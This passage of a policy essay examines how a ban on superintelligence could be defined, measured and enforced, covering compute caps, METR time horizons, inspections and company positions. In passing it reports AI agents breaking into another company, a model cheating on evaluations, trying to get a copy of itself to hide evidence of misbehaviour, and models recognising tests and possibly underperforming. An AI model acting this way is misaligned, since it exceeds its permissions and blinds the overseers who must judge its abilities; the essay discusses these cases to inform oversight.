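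The group would probably do worse than this. Genewein and colleagues use "human-level" to mean the median person, and a million people of median ability are not equivalent to a research institute. Identical copies may share blind spots, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much such a group gains beyond extra labor. More copies also wouldn't shorten a drug trial, which takes as long as the patients take to respond.

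Adding more minds may also bring steeply diminishing returns. A commenter on the study guide, using lists of significant advances, calculated that output per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. Other commenters replied that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries, and the discussion did not settle the question. But even if the million copies were only a thousandth as productive as the arithmetic implies, they would do 600 person-years of work every day.

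The group would therefore probably be superintelligent at work that people can divide up and check, such as searching software for flaws, but not at running a clinical trial. A legal definition that requires an AI to outperform people at "essentially all" tasks might never cover the group.

### Rules that could catch the group

A limit on training compute would not stop a company from training one lawful model and running many cooperating copies of it. A definition that compares a "system" with people would cover those copies only if the law counted them as a single system. Genewein and colleagues count them that way, and say that one superintelligence may consist of millions of instances. Miotti now describes superintelligence as "swarms of fully autonomous AI systems" that could outcompete humanity, which also covers a threat that comes from the number of systems.

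Aguirre's cap on running speed is the most promising rule, since it applies to connected models and their software together. Aguirre estimates that a model needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second to process text as fast as a person. Using the lower figure, the million copies need

10^15 × 50 × 10^6 = 5 × 10^22 FLOP per second,

which is 500 times his cap of 10^20. A company that obeyed the cap could connect 2,000 of the fast copies. They would do 1,200 person-years of work a day, or as much in a year as about 438,000 employees. That is a very large company, but it isn't a country.

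However, the compute needed for human-level thinking varies too much for this to be reliable. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in a reasoning test, and that people solve such puzzles in 10 to 100 seconds. That is about 10^20 FLOP per second, so the cap would allow only one copy of o3 to work at human speed. Every year, better methods reduce the compute needed, so a cap that allows one copy today may allow thousands later.

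Regulators could enforce a limit on scale through the chips. Phones already contain hardware that refuses unapproved software, and Aguirre wants similar features in AI chips. A chip could run only a licensed amount of computation before it needed new permission, or connect only to chips on an approved list. Connection limits work well against training, but copies of a finished model can cooperate by sending each other text, which takes little bandwidth. A copy that writes 500 words a second produces about 3,000 bytes a second, so a 100-megabit home broadband line could carry the output of 4,000 such copies.

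Licensing total computation would avoid this problem, but it would also restrict ordinary services, because a company that answers a billion questions a day needs a huge number of copies of a model working independently. A regulator would have to allow a large total for independent copies and a small one for cooperating copies, and then check which was which. That would not be easy, since OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what more than a thousand of its own agents had done together in July 2026.

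### Models that are never simply human-level

So far the thought experiment has assumed a model that matches people equally well at every task. No such model exists, and probably none ever will. Aguirre points out that people differ enormously at any given kind of work. An AI's strengths also need not go together the way a person's often do. Genewein and colleagues expect the first human-level AI to already be superhuman at many tasks.

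The results of 2026 fit this description. Genewein and colleagues list an AI-generated proof about the equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, many in a form that a computer can check. They also mention nearly a thousand flaws that AI found in Linux, each of which could let an ordinary user take control of a machine. Yet the models in Epoch AI's November test fell short of an ordinary employee.

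AI abilities are uneven, which makes it hard to say when a ban should take effect. Suppose a model beats every mathematician and programmer but runs a six-month project worse than a competent office manager. If the next version matched the office manager, it could use all its superhuman skills on long projects without help, but a regulator waiting for AI to "reach human level" would see only a modest gain on one test.

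Banning only superintelligence is somewhat more feasible because AI abilities are uneven. A model with one persistent weakness would not outperform people at essentially everything, so years could pass between human-level AI, loosely defined, and superintelligence, strictly defined. During those years, the law would permit models that are far better than any person at, for example, breaking into computers.

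The human baseline also rises as people get better tools. If a treaty compared a model with people who could use that same model, the model could never count as superior. Genewein and colleagues avoid this by giving their imaginary experts only the technology of 2010. They also note that a system at expert level in a broad range of fields, and above it in none, would arguably already be a kind of superintelligence, since no person is an expert in everything.

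### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre uses three properties instead of a human level: autonomy (how independently a system acts), generality (how many kinds of task it can handle), and intelligence (how well it does them). He thinks the worst dangers come from systems high in all three, and would permit systems that lack at least one.

A developer of a system with all three would face strict liability, meaning that people harmed by it would not have to prove fault. Every company that helped make or run it could be liable, and in some cases executives could face criminal charges. A judge could also stop clearly dangerous work. To escape this, a developer would have to show that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Aguirre hopes that companies would then choose not to build what he calls full AGI, an AI that does essentially everything at least as well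 as the best human experts. Under his plan, general models could still match typical professionals, and some could match experts, subject to licensing.

The self-driving car, the passive general model and the personal assistant in this table are his examples. The other verdicts come from applying his rules to new cases.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
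| Self-driving car | High | Low | Good at one job | Existing road rules only |
| General model that only answers questions | Low | High | High | Ordinary liability |
| AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | Low | Low | Far above people at one job | Ordinary liability, easily obtained |
| Personal assistant of limited ability | High | High | Limited | Reduced liability |
| Autonomous coding agent | High | Disputed | High | Strict liability, unless the developer proves it is narrow or controllable |
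| A million such personal assistants working together | High | High | Limited in each copy | Reduced liability, but over the speed cap if they count as one system |

AlphaFold easily passes the test because, although it is better than any biologist at its task, a scientist has to choose the protein and decide what to do with the answer. The test works less well for misuse, since a narrow and passive model could still help someone design a virus. Aguirre recognizes this and would probably place an expert virology model under stricter rules despite its low autonomy.

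The coding agent is the harder case, and it matters more because companies now sell such agents widely. Aguirre lists advanced coding assistants among the tools he wants to keep, and an assistant whose suggestions a programmer reviews clearly belongs there. It is less clear that an agent that works alone for days does. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI has translated a program of about 500,000 lines from one programming language into another in under two weeks. The developer of such an agent could argue that it is narrow because it only writes code. But the model inside it is usually general, and code can operate almost anything connected to a computer. In July, OpenAI's agents also had a narrow assignment, and they broke into another company while carrying it out.

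The developer could try to prove that the agent is controllable. Aguirre asks for the probability that the agent will act outside its permitted scope, and a reason to believe that figure. Engineers supply such figures for other safety-critical machines. He hopes that developers will eventually be able to give mathematical proofs for AI, but for now such proofs work only for short programs and simple properties. Without a proof, a strict reading of his test would put today's most useful coding agents under the harshest rules.

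Aguirre concedes in a footnote that improving any one of the three properties tends to improve the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable model that nobody can easily make autonomous. A developer can wrap a question-answering model in software that repeatedly prompts it for the next step and carries out its answers, so a model that qualified as passive could be running a business within a day.

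### Whether any line can hold

Some people conclude that the line has to come before human-level AI. Scher and colleagues set their compute limit low partly to prevent human-level systems that could automate AI research, and the million copies give them another reason. In the first summary of Sanders and Casar's bill, the ban also begins at systems that "match" people. But this line is no clearer, because nobody agrees on when AI becomes human-level either, and Aguirre thinks nobody will agree even when it has. A ban starting there would also have to settle whether it covers the models people already use, whose abilities are uneven.

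Sam Raus (2026) rejects any ban on superintelligence in *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He argues that superintelligence has no agreed definition, so a ban would stop AI models from improving at all. He would instead apply existing laws against hacking, fraud and theft to AI. His objection is fair for bans that rely on words such as "match", but it doesn't apply to a rule about something officials can measure, such as how much computation a group of connected copies uses.

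Autonomy is another possible criterion. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a possible future in which society treats it as taboo for a human-level system to do anything that affects people without their consent. Such a system could suggest actions for a person to approve, or act alone in a closed setting. Narrow systems, such as social media algorithms, would be exempt, though deciding which systems are narrow would still require judgement, as the paper notes.

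A rule of this kind would also limit scale, which may be its greatest advantage. Suppose each of the million copies had to ask for approval each time it did work that would take a person eight hours. Each copy would make 150 requests a day, or 150 million across all copies. If a person spent five minutes on each request, the company would need about 1.6 million full-time reviewers. It would have to run far fewer copies or let its reviewers approve requests without reading them, which an inspector could detect by comparing the number of approvals with the number of reviewers.

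Others think people can keep even greater-than-human systems as tools. In 2019 Eric Drexler proposed Comprehensive AI Services, a model with many specialised AI services in place of a single all-purpose agent. Aguirre supports a version of this in which the combined system is very capable but people can follow how its parts work together. Amodei also believes developers can build powerful AI safely. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, on 30 November 2026 he proposed a legal limit on how fast AI systems can improve AI, to keep people involved, but rejected a pause. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* compares AI to aviation and nuclear energy, which governments manage through standards and administrative procedures.

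Miotti argues in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that superintelligent systems would be agents pursuing their own aims, not tools. That depends partly on how people build them, and Drexler's design is an attempt to build them differently. But Genewein and colleagues cite Drexler's work for the possibility that a market of separate AI services could organise itself into something that acts as one agent, such as a fully automated corporation, without anyone designing it.

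How well people could control such a tool also depends on whether they can check its work. A computer can verify a proof that would take a mathematician a lifetime to read, so a system far better than any mathematician could still be a safe tool for proving theorems. But a minister who asked the same system for a plan to reform the health service would have to take most of it on trust.

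## Could anyone tell in time that a system was nearing superintelligence?

Wherever governments draw the line between permitted AI and superintelligence, officials have to notice that a model is approaching it while they can still stop the developer. People who want an immediate halt to frontier training doubt that anyone will recognise the last safe model in time. A ban limited to superintelligence works only if they are wrong, or if governments can act without waiting for a clear sign that a model is close.

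### What an inspector could check while a developer builds a model

If a treaty let an inspector into a developer's offices and data centres at any time, the inspector could check the planned training compute, forecast the result from smaller runs, test the model during and after training, and watch how staff use it before release.

Planned compute is the easiest to check, but it would have missed much of the recent progress. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, wrote that the large gains of that year had come mostly without larger training runs. In November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, whose models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, according to The Indian Express' *How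 is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Developers forecast a large model's prediction error by training a series of smaller versions and extrapolating from their errors. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies share perplexity, a form of this error, as a common measure for safety standards. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures, which Mowshowitz lists in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart with nearly the same perplexity, because almost all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and reasoning. An inspector relying on even a perfect forecast of GPT-5.2's perplexity would therefore have expected a model about as capable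 as GPT-4.

Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. If two models predict a passage equally well, but one developer's software splits it into 100 tokens and the other's into 80, the second model's error per token is 25% higher.

Forecasts only one model ahead have done better. After testing GPT-5, METR judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves beyond human control. METR later confirmed that OpenAI's next model of this kind, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, improved in line with the trend, but a small step along a known trend is the easiest case to forecast.

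Testing checkpoints, the saved copies of an unfinished model, could reveal a jump in capability before the training run ends, and the MIRI draft would let officials request these copies. But a half-trained model has usually had no post-training, so it may fail at tasks that the finished model would do easily. The inspector would have to post-train the copy to find out. A single METR evaluation also typically takes at least one to two weeks, during which a 90-day training run would advance by 8% to 16% unless the developer paused it.

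After post-training, an inspector can test the model that customers will use. This is the most informative check, but by then somebody could already steal or misuse the model. Better software around it, or more time to reason, may also add abilities that the test didn't show.

Staff often use a model long before customers do. An inspector who tested only released models would have missed three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, all better than anything the public had seen. By watching internal use, an inspector can see how a model handles real work, which tests reproduce poorly. But the model is already running inside the company by then, so if it turned out to be superintelligent, the inspector would have found out too late.

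### How the measures stand

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how far AI agents have come. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt each task six times and fits a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^s)

Here s sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time on a task whose length equals the horizon. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can handle, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

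METR can measure a model's time horizon only if its task set includes tasks the model fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced in January take people eight hours or longer. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and METR could only place its horizon between 5 and 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy." METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set.

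Cheating makes the measurement worse. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore calculated its horizon in three ways:

| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
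| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It concluded from other test results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals. When the measurement failed, the evaluators relied on the assumption that progress had been steady, which is what a warning system is supposed to check.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), its update of 20 November, reports that the abilities AI research depends on are also becoming harder to measure. Models kept improving exponentially at tasks a computer can check but were weaker at tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),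 METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

Scores on other measures are close to the maximum. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, corrected the problems between those dates, so the two scores come from slightly different versions of the test. For ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own memory-management features. If a treaty had set a trigger at 90%, the choice of software would have decided whether the model crossed it.

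Test results may also exaggerate what models can do. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark scores with records of real work inside AI companies. It finds that models at Google complete 80% of real research tasks only when the tasks would take a person about 9 minutes. At OpenAI, the figure is about 16 minutes after adjusting for unclear instructions and broken tools. Estimates based on METR's tasks are 33 to 41 times longer. But models are also improving at real work. OpenAI estimated in November that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

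### Tests above expert level

People write most tests, and they can include only questions whose answers they can check. Almost all the questions are therefore within reach of some expert. Test designers often model the result like this:

chance of solving a problem = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

On a test with 43 problems, all of difficulty 5, a model with ability 8 would miss about two. A model with ability 11 would miss about one problem in every ten attempts at the whole test, and a model with ability 14 about one in every 200 attempts. The second and third models differ in ability by as much as the first and second, but an examiner would usually see perfect scores from both, even if the third model's ability were 50.

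Some tests avoid this ceiling. In chess, programs play one another, and a formula turns the results into ratings. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%, whether or not any person could beat either of them. Examiners could set models against each other in the same way, one attacking a computer network and the other defending it. The results would rank the models but not measure how much damage the winner could do in the world.

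Examiners can also use problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as open mathematical questions with computer-checked proofs, or writing programs that run as fast as possible. A model that solves a problem nobody has solved is clearly ahead of people on that problem, but examiners learn little from a failure, because nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is.

Longer tasks would extend METR's scale, but people would first have to do them so METR knows how long they take. A 1,000-hour task takes one person half a working year and, at $100 an hour, costs $100,000 per attempt. METR already relies on expert estimates for some tasks without good data on human completion times. Measuring perplexity doesn't require human examiners, but it misses gains from post-training, as with GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

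### Models that recognise a test

A test also misleads if the model recognises it and behaves differently. The model might behave better than it would in normal use, or perform below its ability. Underperformance is the greater danger for a treaty that limits ability, because the score would then understate what the model can do.

Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from ordinary use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. That figure doesn't show whether the model then behaves differently, and the model is now old. METR gave no rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, but observed that it reasoned a good deal about the test environment. OpenAI also reported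 incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

METR was nevertheless somewhat reassured, because OpenAI had caught the misbehaviour. It would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10% chance that a model hides its faults. A model that hides them passes the inspection 95% of the time, and one that doesn't passes half the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is hiding something is

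0.10 × 0.95 ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 17%.

With these invented numbers, a clean result makes the inspectors more suspicious. They would need other evidence, such as records of how the developer trained the model and what the model did inside the company. METR thinks tests just before release can't settle the matter, because settling it requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

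### How much warning a time horizon would give

Even a reliable alarm helps only if governments can respond before the model gets much better. The growth in the meantime is

rise in capability = 2^(response time ÷ doubling time).

On METR's original measure, time horizons doubled about every four months. If governments need two years to agree on a response and enforce it, time horizons would double six times at that rate, a 64-fold rise. Two years isn't a pessimistic estimate, since governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from 1994 to 1996 and it still hasn't entered into force.

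| Response time | Doubling every 2 months | Every 4 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 1 year | 64-fold | 8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 2 years | 4,096-fold | 64-fold | 8-fold |
| 4 years | 17 million-fold | 4,096-fold | 64-fold |

The doubling time would be two months if horizons began to grow twice as fast, and eight months is slightly slower than METR's first estimate of about seven. Halving the response time has the same effect as doubling the doubling time. If a treaty already named its inspectors and emergency measures, its parties could respond in six months, and at the four-month rate horizons would grow 2.8-fold in that time instead of 64-fold.

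The effect of a 64-fold rise depends on the starting point. A rise from 16 hours leads to 1,024 hours, about half a working year. A rise from 16 minutes, which Naam calculated for real tasks at OpenAI, leads to 17 hours. The two starting points aren't strictly comparable, because one is for tasks that a model completes half the time and the other is for 80% success. But the results differ enough that the first could mean an emergency and the second a useful assistant.

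The extrapolation has other weaknesses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied METR's assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way, equal to about five months of progress. Equal multiples of the time horizon also aren't equal steps in difficulty. Will Fithian, the statistician who wants an immediate halt to frontier training, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nobody has measured how much harder it is to go from 16 hours to 1,024.

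Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further, arguing that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace workers or endanger humanity. He objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the people METR timed were few and unrepresentative. Many of METR's tasks lack things that make real work hard, such as scarce resources and mistakes with serious consequences. This is a good reason not to treat 1,024 hours as a prediction about office work, but a weaker reason to ignore the trend, because the same objections applied to the earlier models, and successive models still improved on the same kinds of task.

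No particular time horizon marks the beginning of superintelligence. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of valuable work. A model with a horizon of 1,024 hours in software might have a horizon of about 10 hours in another field. It would then fall far short of outperforming people at essentially everything, but it might still be able to do the research that leads to superintelligence.

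Some researchers think even six months may be too slow. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. The magazine calls such timing an outlier and says that most people who fear these disasters expect them to be a few years away.

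### Acting before the evidence is clear

Governments could compensate for a slow response by setting the trigger well below the danger point. Suppose that the danger begins at a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, which is only a guess for the sake of the example. The trigger should then be at

2,000 ÷ 2^(response time ÷ doubling time).

With a two-year response and a four-month doubling time, the trigger is a task length of 31 hours. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career advice group 80,000 Hours, that the strongest available models can already complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If Todd is right, models have already reached the trigger. With a two-month doubling time, the trigger would be half an hour, and models would have passed it by January 2025, for which Bengio and colleagues cite a figure of about 40 minutes. With an eight-month doubling time,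 the trigger would be 250 hours, and models would take another two years to reach it.

Anthropic has already set its own trigger, the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one, and planned to have stronger security and monitoring in place by then. In August 2026 it said it had not reached that threshold. According to Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best estimate for October was that the pace of progress had about doubled, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold. A company and its evaluators can therefore disagree about whether a trigger has been met, even when both have seen the evidence. A treaty would need a rule for such disagreements, for example that the trigger is met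 when the upper end of the estimated range reaches the threshold. That rule would cause more false alarms, and companies would fairly complain that a very early trigger is effectively a pause.

Continuous outside evaluation would reveal a jump sooner. If inspectors noticed it after two weeks instead of three months, the total response would take about 21 and a half months instead of two years, and the 64-fold rise would be about 41-fold. That is a useful but modest gain, because most of the delay comes from governments deciding what to do.

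Outside evaluators also need the right to report what they find. Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redacted details could have helped other developers speed up. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information, and METR warned the public not to rely on its work as formal oversight. Mother Jones points out that access still depends on company policy. A treaty could replace that discretion with a legal duty, but it couldn't remove the uncertainty about what the evidence means. METR wrote that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

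The remaining option is to require developers to get permission for each more capable model, as drug companies must for new medicines. A company may not sell a drug until it has shown that the drug is safe and effective, so nobody has to recognise a dangerous one in time to stop it. Under a similar rule for AI, the response time in the formula would be close to zero, and a model would be delayed if officials were unsure about it. But the rule would also stop next year's models unless officials approved them, which a ban on superintelligence alone was supposed to avoid. Officials would also have to decide what counts as showing safety, using tests that models can get top scores on, cheat on or recognise as tests.

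Approving small steps would reduce that drawback. If each approval allowed the time horizon to double and each review took six months, the horizon would grow 16-fold in two years instead of 64-fold. METR's forecast about GPT-5's successors suggests that evaluators can sometimes predict one small step ahead. But officials would have to measure each doubling, and the tasks METR used for most of 2026 couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

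## How would a ban affect companies that say they are building superintelligence?

Any rule on the most capable models, whether a ban or a permit system, would apply first to about a dozen companies. Some have announced superintelligence as their goal, while others only predict that it will arrive. Under a ban based on intent, this difference would matter to prosecutors, because a stated goal is much better evidence of what a company is trying to do than a forecast is.

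### Stated goals and forecasts

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in June 2024. At its launch, the company said it had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the company was beginning to turn its aim to superintelligence, as Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI στρέφει την προσοχή του στην Τεχνητή «υπερ-νοημοσύνη»* reported. He has also said that OpenAI is, before anything else, "a superintelligence research company", as quoted by Miotti in Persuasion.

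Mark Zuckerberg's letter *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) set Meta the goal of bringing "personal superintelligence to everyone", and the company named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, published *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* in November 2025, which set Microsoft the goal of building superintelligence that stays under human control. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, told its Apsara conference in September 2025 that human-level AI was only a step towards superintelligence.

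Other developers have stated other goals. Google DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek have usually said they aim for human-level AI, although DeepMind's researchers also study how superintelligence might follow from it. Elon Musk's xAI set out in 2023 to understand "the true nature of the universe". Anthropic aims for AI that is "steerable, interpretable and safe", which doesn't specify how capable it should be.

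Anthropic's forecasts are as ambitious as any company's stated goals. In a statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic predicted that AI would resemble a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to become "better than humans at essentially everything", according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, which is close to the Future of Life Institute's definition of superintelligence. A month later Altman said that early versions of true superintelligence might exist by 2028, according to Eurocom's *Сам Алтман* (2026).

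Under ControlAI's British draft, a company's stated goal of building superintelligence could help to prove the intentional offence. A public forecast of superintelligence might help to prove the reckless one, since the company could hardly claim that it never considered the risk. But companies can quickly rewrite their mission statements, and an American company could say that by "superintelligence" it meant AI of any kind, as the US government now does.

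### Alexandr Wang's essay

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving". A mathematician at Anthropic had just claimed to have used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Wang argued that AI research is much less demanding than such a proof, so models will "clearly" be able to automate all of it, as Raj (2026) reported in *Superintelligence is arriving*. He thought the remaining obstacles to models greatly surpassing people in every field were "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

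The proof supports only part of this forecast. Independent mathematicians consider the proof almost certainly valid, according to a *Scientific American* report cited in Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI*. But AI is strongest at work that a computer can check, such as proofs. Know-how and experimentation are also a large part of most jobs, so the gaps Wang lists may take years to close.

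Wang found it hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, or AI that improves itself without limits. He called it "lazy thinking" to say that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is how to build it safely. He wrote that the industry would probably have to leave its "default path" to avoid a "handover" of society to AI.

He didn't say what Meta would do differently. Berkeley statistician Will Fithian pointed out that the essay never suggests that Meta will slow down or stop, or that the government should make it, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The next day Wang defended Meta's record, and ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces his defense. He said that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months over safety, and that Zuckerberg had asked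 all AI companies to spend most of their compute on serving customers instead of on self-improving AI. That request comes closer to a compute limit than anything in the essay, but it doesn't include a specific amount and companies don't have to follow it.

### What a ban would stop and what could continue

A ban would affect Safe Superintelligence most, because it would outlaw the company's only planned product. It would affect Meta, Google and Microsoft least, because Meta and Google earn most of their money from advertising, and Microsoft sells software and cloud computing. OpenAI and Anthropic fall in between. They sell access to existing models, but they need better ones to keep customers from leaving for a rival.

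Under a limit like MIRI's, which leaves existing models in use, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling chatbots and coding agents, connect them to more software and make them cheaper to run. They might become more profitable. A hypothetical company with $40 billion in annual revenue that spends $15 billion running its models and $35 billion developing new ones loses $10 billion a year. If a ban ended all the spending on new models, the company would make $25 billion a year for as long as its customers stayed, and no rival could lawfully win them over with a much better model.

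These figures are invented, and a real company couldn't cancel all that spending at once, because much of it goes on data centres it has already ordered or built. It could use some of the chips in those data centres to serve customers, but its investors would probably still lose money, since they paid for growth. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 after the largest initial offering in history, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. xAI raised $20 billion in one funding round to expand its infrastructure and AI development, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. A ban announced years in advance would hurt these investors much less than a sudden one.

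A compute limit's effect on a company's next training run depends on how high the limit is. Anthropic, for example, has postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would almost certainly forbid that run, while a limit of 10^27 FLOP might allow it. A ban that restricted research instead of compute could allow the run but still stop Anthropic from letting Claude plan it.

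Governments would also have to decide what counts as an existing model. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan, reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. If a treaty allowed every model that existed when it took effect, it would allow those models too, and companies would rush to finish more while diplomats negotiated. A cut-off date set when the talks began would remove that incentive.

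### The companies' own plans for slowing down

More than a thousand employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July. They wrote that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Signatories include Amodei, Sutskever, the OpenAI research leaders Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies within hours, according to Infobae's *Empleados de OpenAI, Anthropic y Google piden poder frenar la inteligencia artificial* (2026).

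The open letter from frontier lab employees asks for the ability to slow AI development but doesn't ask anyone to slow down. Mowshowitz observes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this is partly why so many people signed. The signatories disagree about what should come next. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

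Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He proposed that every leading company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The evaluators would get offices, access badges and company laptops, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026). Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

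Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators at OpenAI as well. Musk posted "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not address Amodei's first worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

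Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. None of its commitments mentions the pace of AI development. The signatories promise internal controls on their models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the process, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. Each company picks its own auditor and tests. Microsoft's chief executive attended but didn't sign, and the accord can't be enforced in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. "Super intelligence" is the government's new name for AI, so the accord's title doesn't show that the companies accept limits on superintelligence.

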